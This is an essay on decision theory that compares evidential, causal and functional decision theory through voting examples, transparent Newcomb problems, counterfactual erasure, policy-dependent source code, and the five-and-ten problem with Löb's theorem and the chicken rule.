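Defenders of logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT, agree with CDT's defenders that people shouldn't vote just to receive good news. Arbital endorses the charge that EDT leads to "an irrational policy of managing the news". Logical decision theorists instead count other voters because those voters share their reasoning. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an FDT agent who imagines not voting also imagines other voters staying at home, and the voters most similar to her are the most likely to do so. People often object to non-voters that if everyone thought like that, nobody would vote. FDT makes this a reason for the individual to vote. The paper argues that if you want your ideas represented, it would be disastrous to make sure that the people who most share them don't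 vote.

EDT can count people whom FDT does not. The other 2,500 protest voters are similar to the voter but don't follow her procedure, so her vote may be evidence about theirs even though their votes don't depend on the result of her reasoning. This is why FDT gives 1,002 in this example and EDT can give 2,002. Someone who thinks dependence comes in degrees could also count part of the 2,500 under FDT. If a tenth of them would change their votes along with hers, the FDT figure would rise by 500.

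A voter who takes credit for 501 votes should also take responsibility for the trouble of 501 trips to the polls, at least if she cares about the people who make them. If each trip costs \$10 worth of trouble, her decision to vote costs the group \$5,010. She may also be counting too many people. Very few people have heard of FDT, and someone who votes because of it may not be following the same procedure as neighbours who vote out of habit. Its defenders can answer that the theory only removes an objection to voting, and that she still acts on the same ordinary motives as her neighbours. It is hard to say whether that is enough to make the procedures the same. The group that shares her choice of candidate may also be much smaller than the group that shares her decision to vote.

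### When the opponents move too

So far, every stranger whose vote is correlated with hers has moved in the same direction as she did. But what brings her back to Archer might drive other people away. Suppose he gives a fierce speech in the last week. It wins over people like her, and it also alarms 4,000 wavering voters who had been leaning towards him. If she finds herself voting for Archer, that is evidence that the speech was effective on both groups. Say that the correlation is 0.05 with each of her 3,000 fellow protesters and −0.04 with each of the 4,000. If both groups are as evenly divided as each other beforehand, the additional shift is

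$$2 \times 3000 \times 0.05 - 2 \times 4000 \times 0.04 = 300 - 320 = -20.$$

Even after adding the 2 votes from her own ballot, her vote for Archer is slightly bad news for Archer.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers a plan to raise taxes that brings out as many opponents as supporters. The two sides cancel, so the only good news left in voting is the small chance that the vote decides the election. Exact cancellation is very unlikely, as the reply points out, but whether the total is positive or negative matters more than whether it is exactly zero, and a voter in a polarized country may have little idea which side the same news will stir up more. The paper accepts that EDT can sometimes recommend staying at home, because if a voter belongs to a small minority, her decision to abstain might be evidence that a larger number of opponents will abstain too.

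It also accepts that EDT may sometimes recommend voting for the candidate one likes less. Suppose someone votes more or less at random but has noticed that the candidate she votes for always loses. Voting for the candidate she likes less would then be a sign that the one she prefers will win. This advice can't apply to most people, because most people can't vote the opposite way from most others. If one person out of ten always differs from the other nine, each of the nine still agrees with eight people. But anyone it does apply to would be casting a vote that can only hurt the candidate she wants, which is a very clear example of managing the news.

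Opponents are less of a problem for FDT. When the voter supposes that her procedure returned "Archer", the speech stays the same, and so do the votes of people who react to it. Opponents matter only if their own reasoning depends on the same procedure. A very loyal opponent may well follow it with the candidates' names swapped, asking whether it is worth the trouble to vote for the side she prefers. If so, the reasoning that leads the voter to vote also leads her opponent to vote.

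### Reasons that don't need a correlation

Most people who vote for ordinary reasons don't need any of this. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan argue that voting can be rational on purely causal grounds if people care about others as well as themselves. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), they put the chance that a voter in an American swing state decides a presidential election at about one in ten million, at the optimistic end. Suppose that the better president would be worth \$50 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is then

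$$\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \times 300{,}000{,}000 \times \$50 = \$1{,}500,$$

which is plenty for an hour in a queue. In a bigger country, a single vote is less likely to decide the result, but more people benefit if it does, so the product needn't shrink. Edlin and colleagues also think that this keeps turnout stable. If fewer people vote, each vote has a better chance of being decisive, which gives some of the others a reason to return.

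This works less well where the result is hardly in doubt. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of New Jersey in the 2020 presidential election, where *The Economist* gave the leading candidate well over a 99% chance of winning, so a vote there had almost no chance of deciding the election. But the same things may influence voters in New Jersey and in the swing states, so a New Jersey vote can still be evidence about a close result elsewhere. The dispute over evidence therefore matters most in practice in safe states, and anyone who thinks people there have a duty to vote for the sake of the result will probably need something like EDT or FDT to defend that view.

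The protest voter also had a causal reason of this kind in her own election. If the forecast could have been wrong by 613 votes, her vote had some chance of deciding the result, and the more people the result affects, the more that chance is worth.

### The voter's illusion

People seem to treat their votes as evidence, whether or not they should. The psychologists Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of a good outcome even when the acts don't cause it. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the forearm in the water again. The experimenters told some of them that people with a long life expectancy can bear the cold better after exercise, and told the others that such people bear it less well. On the second trial, the students' tolerance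 changed in whichever direction they had heard was a sign of a long life, even though keeping an arm in cold water for a few more seconds doesn't make anyone live longer.

The second experiment, on voting, used 315 undergraduates. Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, from the same archive of student notes, describes the set-up. Each student imagined supporting Party A in a fictional country where two parties had 4 million supporters each and another 4 million people were independents. Some students read that the independents would decide the election, because supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates. The rest read that the independents would split evenly, so the party that got more of its own supporters to the polls would win.

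A single vote had the same effect on the result under both theories. But under the second, a student who voted could take their own vote as a sign that other supporters of Party A were voting too. Quattrone and Tversky found that students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote. According to Wikisum, these students were also more likely to think their decision would affect other supporters of the party. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

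The name fits only some of the ways the students might have been thinking. They were wrong if they believed that voting could make other people vote, but if they only took their own vote as a sign that other supporters would vote, they were probably right, and EDT's defenders would say they were also right to act on it. Even a faint correlation adds up in a group this large. If the correlation between any two supporters is 0.0001, a student who votes should expect about 400 more of the other 4 million to vote than if she stayed at home. Wikisum reports a difference in beliefs about affecting others, which is some evidence that the students held the mistaken causal belief.

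Students who read that their own party's turnout would decide the election may also have felt a stronger duty to do their share, without treating their vote as evidence of anything. The experiment can't easily exclude this, because the theory that makes a vote a useful sign also makes the party's supporters sound more important. Another objection, from Wikisum, is that the survey was hypothetical, and people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in an imaginary one. The cold-water experiment is more convincing because the students had to do something unpleasant.

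Later psychological work supports the idea that people use their own choices as evidence, though much of it concerns beliefs rather than decisions to vote. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites many studies in which people who do something give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. Koestner and colleagues studied this effect in the 1992 Canadian referendum. Part of the effect may come from spending time with like-minded friends, or from wanting to be in the majority. But a 1998 review by Krueger found that people tend to estimate a group's behaviour more accurately when asked what they would do themselves. So their own answer seems to be evidence about the group, even if they sometimes give it too much weight.

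In *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) proposed that people mistake doing something for finding something out only when they have room to interpret the act either as something they chose or as something they merely observed happening. They tested this in four experiments in which people tracked a dot. The cold water left the students plenty of room for interpretation, since nobody knows exactly how long she can bear it, and it is easy to mistake a bit of extra effort for a strong heart. A ballot leaves much less, because the voter knows that she is choosing a candidate. If she deceives herself at all, it is more likely to be about why she chose him.

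The Swede who started voting because of similar minds in a very large universe accepts that he has no causal influence over them, but he also hopes that by voting he may help to ensure that they vote. On his own account, his vote can only give him evidence about what they do. His case shows how easily even a careful person can slip from treating a vote as evidence to treating it as a cause. He may reasonably care about the elections these minds vote in, but they can't vote in Sweden, so their votes add nothing to the margin there.

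## Decide which observed facts to keep when they depend on the kind of agent you are

The estimates of how many strangers would have joined the voter assumed that she hadn't read the forecast, but she had. It showed Boyd winning by 613 votes, with the protest votes already counted. Suppose the forecaster is so good that his last figure is always exactly right. If she holds that figure fixed and imagines voting for Archer, Boyd still wins by 613, so one of Archer's actual supporters must have voted for Boyd instead, and her vote would have gained Archer nothing.

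This odd result follows from the sensible-sounding rule that you keep what you have observed and vary the inside only in ways that could physically have produced it. Under this rule, she never has to doubt what she has read, and no miracle is needed. The rule keeps fewer facts about the outside than Loewer's macrostate rule, since a ballot she hasn't seen can change. To apply it, she considers every lawful history in which she makes all her actual observations and still votes for Archer, and works out what else is true in those histories. They may contain very strange things, or there may be no such histories.

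### The jury and the conspiracy

Stuart Armstrong's *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* uses a trial to show how strange things get into a counterfactual. A jury is trying RM for killing Tybalt C. A journalist who is testifying blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to explain that the conviction is spent, and instructs the jury to reason as if RM had not been in the brawl. The instruction matters because the brawl would be nearly conclusive evidence of bad character, and a man of bad character would almost certainly be guilty, given the other evidence.

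Suppose a juror removes the brawl but keeps everything she heard in court. She now has to explain why a journalist mentioned a brawl that RM wasn't in and why a judge spoke of his conviction for it. Say that she gave a conspiracy against RM one chance in 1,000 beforehand, and that a conspiracy would certainly have produced these remarks. Without a conspiracy or a brawl, the chance of both remarks is one in 100,000. Then

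$$P(\text{conspiracy} \mid \text{no brawl, remarks}) = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 0.99.$$

She acquits RM because nobody needs a conspiracy to frame a guilty man. The judge wanted her to ignore a piece of evidence against him, but she has treated it as the best evidence in his favour.

The conspiracy comes from keeping the remarks after removing the brawl that caused them. Armstrong presents this as a problem for surgery, but ordinary surgery on the brawl would also remove the remarks.

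Causal surgery has more trouble with a tattoo. Suppose the jury has seen that RM has the tattoo of the Montague gang and knows that every member of the gang took part in the brawl. If being a member led him to take part, surgery on his participation leaves his membership unchanged. The jury must then believe that he belongs to the gang, that every member took part, and that he didn't, which is a contradiction. But if the brawl was an initiation and taking part made him a member, removing his participation also removes his membership. The answer therefore depends on the direction of the causal arrow between membership and participation.

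If the juror cuts no arrows and insists that everything has an ordinary cause, she has to explain how a man outside the gang got its tattoo. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who tattoos people in their sleep. A juror who believes this may suspect that other strange things happened in the case, and acquit RM for that reason.

Armstrong's first repair is to stop requiring the imagined world to fit the observations. The juror imagines the closest world in which the journalist and the judge never made their remarks and RM has no tattoo. She knows this isn't the actual world, but it is an ordinary one that involves no conspiracy. This approach needs a measure of how close two worlds are, which Armstrong leaves for later.

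This repair helps less if the juror is RM's old friend and watched him plan the brawl for days, because she would have to set aside a large part of her own life. Armstrong suggests that she reason as an ordinary juror would about an ordinary defendant. What she should put in place of her own knowledge depends on the purpose of the counterfactual. For example, a palaeontologist might have to suppose that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago instead of 66 million. If the purpose is to imagine that a television commentator who gave that date knows his subject, she can think about the commentator and ignore the fossils. But if she is meant to imagine that palaeontologists conspired to hide that date, she has to set aside what she knows about her colleagues.

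A trial's settled purpose is to treat the accused fairly, but the voter has to choose her own purpose. The forecast is evidence for her and also one of her reasons for voting for Boyd. If she imagines never having read it, she must also imagine not believing that Archer had no chance, and that change alone might have led her to vote for him.

### When only one choice fits what you have seen

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts \$1 million in the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the \$1,000 behind. She is never wrong. The agent sees the \$1 million in the second box.

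If the agent holds this observation fixed, she must be about to take only one box, since the predictor would have left the second box empty for anyone who would take both. No state of her brain that leads her to take both is compatible with what she sees. Evidential decision theory (EDT) can't assign a value to taking both boxes, because it would have to condition on an event with probability zero.

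We could let the predictor make occasional mistakes. If she is right 99% of the time, a few people who take both boxes do see the million, and they leave with \$1,000 more than the others who see it. So if the agent keeps her observation, both EDT and causal decision theory (CDT) recommend taking both. But people who would do that rarely get to see the million. Suppose the agent chooses a policy before she walks in, and that she takes both boxes anyway if the second one is empty. Her two policies are worth

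$$\text{leave the \$1,000 on seeing the million:} \quad 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 990{,}010,$$

$$\text{take both on seeing the million:} \quad 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

Allowing mistakes therefore gives each option a value, but the advice still depends on whether she keeps what she saw. In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, Chris Leong also objects to this fix because people may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from a nearly perfect one.

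Jessica Taylor, who writes about the foundations of decision theory, gives an example that involves no predictor. You study physics and discover that you are a robot with source code A. You believe that you can do either X or Y, and you do X. Later you run A on everything you had observed before choosing, and it returns X. To say that you could have done Y, you would have to say that A could have returned Y on those same observations, but it is a matter of logic that A returns X on them.

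Functional decision theory (FDT) supposes the contradiction anyway. The other responses change either what the robot saw or the question.

### Erasing the million

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Leong builds everything from raw counterfactuals, which are consistent throughout. Surgery changes only the choice and leaves the past as it was, so someone who has been a defector right up to the moment of choice suddenly cooperates. He thinks surgery is useful because it usually gives the same answer as a raw counterfactual and saves us the work of rewriting the past. It fails when a consistent past would have to differ in something that matters to the problem, such as what a predictor foresaw.

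If the agent's observations leave only one consistent option, Leong erases some of them. With the transparent boxes, this works as follows.

1. Erase the information about what the agent will decide.
2. Erase the fact that she sees the million, because it gives her decision away.
3. List the consistent worlds. In one of them she is a person who leaves the \$1,000, so she sees the million and takes it home. In the other she is a person who takes both boxes, so she finds the second one empty and gets \$1,000.
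4. Pick the better world, which is the one where she takes one box.

The third step has a gap because the predictor has to predict what a two-boxer would do on seeing the million, which a two-boxer can never see. Leong fills this gap with the example of a driver who finds a man dying in the desert. The driver will take him to town only if she foresees that he will pay her \$50 when they arrive. If she is never wrong, a man who never pays can't end up in town, so asking what he would do there assumes a contradiction.

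Leong therefore asks what the man would do given an input that represents being in town. Let $o$ be the observations that a paying passenger would make, $f(o)$ the label of the situation they indicate, and $d$ the rule by which the non-payer decides. The prediction about him is $d(f(o))$. His rule can specify an output for this input even though he will never receive it. That output is "don't pay", so the driver leaves him in the desert.

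We can also erase the wrong amount. Suppose that after taking one box the agent may choose between \$1,000 and \$2,000 more, and after taking both she may choose between nothing and \$10 million more. If we erase everything about how she decides, we no longer know which she would pick, so "the agent who takes one box" has no definite reward. Leong suggests treating all her choices as one policy. The best policy that starts by taking one box earns \$1,002,000, and the best that starts by taking both earns \$10,001,000.

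Dawn Drescher's *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* (2022) gives the agent a choice without erasing any observed facts. If the predictor works by simulating her, she can't be sure that she isn't the simulation. Suppose the chance that she is the simulation is one half. If she is, taking both boxes leaves the real box empty and costs the real person at least \$999,000. If she is the real person, taking both boxes gains her \$1,000. As long as she cares about the real person's money, even under CDT she should take one box. But as Leong points out, the predictor might use high-level reasoning about her instead of simulating her completely, in which case she couldn't be a simulation.

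Leong later decided "erasure" was a misleading name for what he was doing with the boxes. Instead of assuming that the agent sees a full box, he now prefers to assume only that either she sees one or the predictor simulates her seeing one. He also thinks social convention determines which assumptions we may relax while still calling it the same problem.

In the discussion of Leong's essay, Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, objects to the idea that a choice becomes trivial once the observations settle it. He imagines a perfect predictor who only cooks you dinners she predicts you will eat. If she serves you something horrible, you know that you will eat it, because otherwise she wouldn't have cooked it. Demski thinks you should refuse it anyway, because being disposed to refuse food you dislike is what stops her from serving it.

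Leong can agree with the advice. He objects only to the description, because anyone who is really in a situation is in a possible one. In his view, a diner with that plate in front of her could not refuse, and the refusal is only a rule's response to an input.

### If the robot had acted differently, it would have had different code

Taylor also lets the robot's observation change, but her reason is that a program carries out exactly one policy. A policy assigns an act to every sequence of observations, and a program can't return both X and Y on the same input. So if the robot's policy had been to do Y on seeing code A, its code would have been some other program, B, and the robot would have seen B when it looked at its own code. Taylor calls this "policy-dependent source code".

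On this view, the robot was wrong to ask what would have happened if it had seen A and then done Y, because it changed its act but kept an observation that only a robot with its actual policy could have made. To find out what the other robot would have done, we have to look up what its policy tells it to do when it sees B.

Taylor drops the usual assumption that what you see now can depend on what you did earlier but not on what you will do later. If the robot's code had been B, the programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to write it. She expects these changes to trace back to different initial conditions, different laws, different chance events or a different place in the world for the robot. Dorr also holds that the past would have differed, but the differences in Taylor's account may be large enough for anyone to notice.

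Every world Taylor considers is consistent, so the robot can reason about it indefinitely without reaching a contradiction, which is an advantage over FDT. But she admits that the theory doesn't determine a single B. One reader suggested a program exactly like A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor accepts this as one version of her idea, the one that changes the code as little as possible. Another reader pointed out that the process that produced the code must then be different too.

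### The robot that goes right

Demski's main objection is that the consistent worlds in which an agent acts out of character may be unusual in other ways. Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a left path that always pays 10 and a right path that pays 5. It has learned this and goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to consider consistent worlds in which a robot with its experience goes right. Say that in 90% of these worlds the right path pays 5, as it really does, and in the other 10% it pays 100. Then going right scores

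$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 100 = 14.5,$$

which is more than 10. The robot goes right and gets 5. The lucky worlds need to make up only slightly more than one in 19 of the total for this to happen.

We have some reason to expect worlds like these. A robot that has always found more on the left and still goes right must have something odd in its program, and whatever caused this may have made the world odd too. Perhaps its programmers knew that something valuable would occasionally lie on the right. Gallow's speaker on the roof reasoned the same way about the net. Her reasoning doesn't endanger her while she is only talking, but the robot acts on its conclusion.

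Experience may not correct the robot's mistake either. Demski imagines programs with a built-in exception that makes them go right if, after at least $N$ turns, they have gone right on at most $1/N$ of them. If a tenth of the worlds that contain such programs are very rewarding, he expects one of those worlds to look tempting by about $N = 10$. Once the real robot has gone left more than 90% of the time, it is in the same position as the program in that world, so it goes right in case it is that program. It would then go right about one time in ten and average 9.5 a turn instead of 10. Each time it goes right and gets only 5, it can rule out some of the very rewarding worlds, but not those in which the big reward comes the next time. Demski says he is guessing how such a robot would reason and that this outcome is far from certain.

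Taylor replies that every method requires supposing something strange here. If a robot that means to collect as much as possible goes right, then going right may really collect the most, the robot may have been pursuing some other goal, or it may not have been maximizing anything. Someone who keeps the code fixed and supposes that it returned "right" has to accept the first explanation, which Taylor finds the hardest to imagine. She thinks a robot that intends to go right on the hundredth turn should expect to discover that it was never a pure maximizer.

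Taylor is probably right about which explanation is the most plausible, but Demski doubts that the rewards in the most plausible world where the robot goes right have anything to do with what the robot should do in the actual world. Taylor grants that the worlds may be "weird in a problematic way" and compares the difficulty to the smoking problem, in which an act is also evidence about where the agent came from. Afterward, Demski found her approach more plausible than before but still expected it to fail as he had described.

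We can avoid the bad result by using the program that differs from A only on this turn and keeping the rewards as the robot has found them. Going right then scores 5. But we then have to explain how the robot came to have that program. Tracing its causes back through the programmers and their reasons brings back the unusual worlds, while stopping at the program amounts to surgery again.

Erasing some of what the robot knows could also help. Suppose the robot forgets that it is a maximizer and considers every strategy it might have, from always going left to always going right. Going right is then no longer evidence of an odd program, because the robot no longer knows what program is normal for it. But it must remember the rewards it got on each path, or it will have no reason to go left. So it has to erase the facts about what kind of robot it is and keep the facts about the paths, even though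 it learned both from the same walks.

### No fact about what would have happened

Taylor has also defended "counterfactual nonrealism", the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, only what it does and what it observes. Before the agent acts, it doesn't know which act it will choose, so several are possible as far as it can tell. It can work out what would certainly follow from each act and pick the one with the best result. Each conditional it uses, "if I do this, that will happen", claims only that it won't do the act without getting the result. If the agent goes left, every such conditional about going right is trivially true, because it didn't go right. An agent that becomes sure of its own act too early can misuse these trivial truths.

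She has compared acting to spending a dollar at a vending machine. Before you spend it, you can plan to buy a candy bar or a gumball. Once you have bought the candy bar, the dollar is gone. In the logic she uses for this, using a premise consumes it, so you can't use the logic to state both what the dollar bought and what it would have bought instead. Alternatives exist while you are planning, but the world contains no facts about the ones you didn't carry out.

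Taylor once left nonrealism for policy-dependent code, partly because nonrealism makes it hard for one agent to judge another. For example, an observer who already knows the robot will go left sees only one option for it, while the robot still sees two. But policy-dependent code also has a drawback, since it needs a collection of possible universes and not just this one. The work with the vending machine moved her back towards nonrealism.

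Taylor goes further in *A philosophical kernel* (2025). She rejects surgery because it implies unobservable breaches of physical law, and she rejects supposing that a calculation came out differently because this is contradictory. She is willing to say that there may be no general fact about which act best achieves an agent's goal, rather than conclude that EDT is right. We can still observe that some people do better in business than others and that their success correlates with how they make decisions. But this is an outsider's assessment, and she doesn't assume that it can be turned into advice for the person deciding. She offers the view as a bare starting point that people can add to later.

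*Decisions are not about changing the world* (2018), by the blogger shminux, takes a similar view. He thinks that making a decision is finding out which possible world you live in, like a passenger who keeps seeing new scenery and thinks she is driving. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the only possible worlds are one where you take one box and are rich and one where you take both and aren't. Making the boxes transparent adds no new worlds, so he thinks it makes no difference.

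One reader replied that real steering wheels do steer cars, and that people who deny that humans make decisions still ask what a driverless car decided before it crashed. This is a fair objection to picturing the decider as a passenger, but a nonrealist doesn't need that picture. She can accept that people make decisions and that their decisions have effects, and deny only that there are facts about what effects decisions nobody made would have had.

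That is hard to accept on election night, because the voter's regret would then be about nothing. *A philosophical kernel* does let her ask instead what would follow, under the actual laws, if the universe had started in a particular different state. This is a mathematical question with a definite answer, but she has to specify the starting state, and a great many of them lead to a vote for Archer.

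### A letter about termites

The result of counting possible worlds depends on when the count starts, so counting doesn't avoid the question of which facts to keep. *Decisions are not about changing the world* discusses a puzzle in which a woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her \$1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. The predictor sends her a letter asking for \$1,000 if either there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this. When she receives it, she has to decide whether to pay.

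Suppose one house in a hundred has termites.

| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average before any letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who pays | no letter, loses \$1,000,000 | letter, loses \$1,000 | loses \$10,990 |
| A person who refuses | letter, loses \$1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing | loses \$10,000 |

Shminux compares people who pay with people who refuse before any letter arrives, and concludes that it is better to be someone who refuses. Both kinds of people have termites equally often, but those who pay also lose \$1,000 whenever they have no termites. But if the recipient keeps the fact that the letter has come, only two consistent worlds remain: one where she pays and has no termites, and one where she refuses and has them. Paying then looks \$999,000 better, even though it has no effect on whether she has termites.

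This is awkward for Leong. He erased the million because only one choice was consistent with seeing it. Here both choices are consistent with the letter, so the woman doesn't have to erase it, and *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* allows her to pick the best of the consistent worlds that remain. She would then pay. CDT gets the same answer as shminux without erasing anything, because it holds the termites fixed whatever she does about the letter.

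### Who decides what to erase

Demski's general objection is that erasure has too many free parameters. We can easily say that the right choice of what to forget would solve the problem, but we could equally say that the right theory of counterfactuals would. Leong answers that nobody rejects deontology for leaving a lot open at the start, and that consistent worlds are at least easier to justify than contradictory ones. He would be satisfied for now if an outside judge with full knowledge of the case could use erasure to say whether somebody decided well. Demski wants the agent itself to be able to use erasure, because it has to choose with its own knowledge and there may be no outside judge.

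The examples suggest that you should erase any observation that would have been different if you had been disposed to act differently. This rule covers the million, the robot's code and the letter, and explains why you should erase the letter even though both choices are consistent with it. But "would have been different" is itself a counterfactual about your own decision, so the rule leads back to Goodman's circle.

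We could instead choose whichever way of erasing works best. In *\$1000 USD prize*, Leong argues that this is circular too, because finding out which works best means imagining that we adopt different ones and imagining the circumstances in which we might use them, and both are counterfactuals. Leong doesn't think the circularity is fatal, since any investigation of what is true also has to start by assuming that some things are true.

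The circularity matters less when someone can find out how an observation came about. The voter could ask the forecaster about his methods. If he interviewed everyone separately and she alone had said she was voting for Archer, he would have published a margin of 611 against Archer. If he interviewed only her and assumed that the other 3,000 protest voters would do as she did, he would have put Archer ahead by 5,389, and she would never have read that Archer had no chance.

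## Guard against false counterfactuals when an agent can predict itself

An "if" claim about an act that never happens is trivially true, so an agent that is certain it won't do something can truthfully say that if it does, it will get nothing, or that if it does, it will get a million dollars. A spurious counterfactual is a claim of this kind that an agent relies on when it chooses. An agent that wrongly concludes its best option would turn out badly won't take that option, so it may never discover the error.

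### A program that takes the smaller bill

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its surroundings, which give it whichever bill it takes. Demski and Garrabrant give the program this procedure.

1. Spend a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get $x$, and if I take 10, I get $y$", where $x$ is greater than $y$.
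2. If the search succeeds, take 5.
3. If it fails, take 10.

If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the \$5 bill, even though we would expect the search to fail because the \$10 bill is worth more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. We would like to be able to prove, within such a system, that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that we mostly can't. The system proves "if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true" only when it also proves $P$ itself. So if we can show within the system that a proof of $P$ would guarantee that $P$ is true, then there is a proof of $P$. In symbols, with $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable",

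$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

This program acts on the proofs it finds, so a proof about its own choice can cause that choice. Let $P$ be "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of $P$.
2. The program then finds this proof, or another one that favours 5, and takes 5.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. It doesn't take 10, so the second half of $P$ is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
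5. So if there is a proof of $P$, then $P$ is true. We needed only logic and the code to work this out, so the system can prove it too.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of $P$. The program finds it and takes 5.

Each of these steps is correct, and $P$ is true. But $P$ is true only because the program takes 5, and the program takes 5 because it has proved $P$. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the program more likely to find the proof.

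Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making 10 the default. A fairer design would have the agent look for any proof of what each act pays and take the better act. If the agent tries short proofs first, it takes 10, because the payoffs in such simple surroundings can be proved in a few lines. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the surroundings become more complicated. If we replace the surroundings with a program that pays exactly the same but is much harder to analyse, the agent finds the spurious proof first.

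*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the problem to the program's knowledge of its own search order. The program can look up whether any statement is provable. For each act, it goes down a fixed list of possible payoffs and records the first one that provably follows. Suppose the list for taking the \$10 bill starts with 0 and the list for taking the \$5 bill starts with 5. If the program could prove that it won't take the \$10 bill, every claim about what follows from taking it would be provable. The program would then record 0 for the \$10 bill and 5 for the \$5 bill, so it would leave the \$10 bill. A proof that it won't take the \$10 bill would therefore guarantee that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Without knowing the order of the lists, the program couldn't work out that it would record 0.

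### When the act is only improbable

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent that is certain it won't take the \$10 has to divide zero by zero to evaluate taking it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform.

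A little uncertainty about its own choice lets an agent condition on each option without dividing by zero, but the answer may still be useless. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to choose the worse option and will choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If the agent supposes that it chooses the better option, it must also suppose that it is damaged and would pay a large sum to have itself reset, so the worse option can look better.

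Suppose a cosmic ray has a one in a million chance of making the agent take the \$10, and the repair costs \$20. The agent also has a one in a billion chance of taking the \$10 on purpose. Then

$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{takes } 10) = \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + 10^{-9}} \approx 0.999,$$

and taking the \$10 is worth about $10 - 20 \times 0.999 = -9.98$ dollars. The agent takes the \$5, which keeps deliberate choices of the \$10 rare and the figure of 0.999 high. If it took the \$10 on purpose half the time, the ray would hardly matter, the \$10 would be worth almost exactly \$10, and the agent would go on to take it every time. Both habits confirm themselves, and nothing in the formula favours the good one.

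Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the main problem with conditioning on an act is that it brings in whatever might actually cause the agent to perform it, which may have nothing to do with the act's consequences. They consider this a bigger problem than the act having probability zero. Uncertainty also doesn't always block the argument from Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual error when it reasons about the case where it does.

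### Keeping one's own act unpredictable

Vladimir Nesov suggested a blunt remedy called the "chicken rule". Before comparing payoffs, the program checks whether it can prove that it won't perform some act. If it can, it performs that act immediately. This would make the proof's conclusion false, so a proof system that proves only truths can't contain such a proof. The rule also prevents the system from proving the spurious claim that taking 10 pays 0, because that claim and the genuine proof that taking 10 pays 10 would together prove that the program doesn't take 10.

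Benson-Tilsen gets the same effect by starting every list with the highest possible payoff, so that any act the program rules out looks as good as possible. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only search order that guarantees the best act whatever the true payoffs are, so something like the chicken rule is unavoidable for this simple class of programs. Benson-Tilsen still finds it unsatisfactory, because the program deliberately undermines its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that a program able to edit its own code would keep the rule.

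The rule also doesn't help when one agent judges another. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, study a procedure that goes through outcomes from best to worst and picks the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. They apply it to a program that always chooses "low", when "medium" would be better and "high" better still. The procedure can prove that this program never chooses "medium", so it can also prove that choosing "medium" leads to the best outcome. If it considers "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium". The procedure avoids this mistake when deciding for itself, because it would act on any such proof and so refute it.

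Outsiders may also know what the agent will do without proving it from the agent's code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures a number just before choosing it, and at no other time. Someone with its brain scans could show that it will choose 5. If the agent saw the scans and applied the chicken rule to them, it would have to choose 10, and then the scans would no longer reveal its choice.

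Trying each act at random now and then, which researchers call exploration, is a milder version of the same idea. *Troll Bridge*, an essay that presents results by Sam Eisenstat, connects the two through a series of rules. An agent can perform an act if it has proved that it won't, if it gives the act probability zero, or if it gives the act a probability below some small threshold. Or it can explore. Under the first two rules, an agent whose logic is sound never has to perform an act because of the rule, but with a threshold it sometimes does.

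Exploration deals well with the cosmic ray. If the agent explores one time in a hundred and then picks a bill at random, it takes the \$10 at least 0.5% of the time for a harmless reason. The chance that a ray is responsible when it takes the \$10 falls to about 0.0002, so taking the \$10 has an expected value of \$9.996, and the agent learns to take it. The random choices lower its average only slightly, from \$10 to \$9.975. But the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

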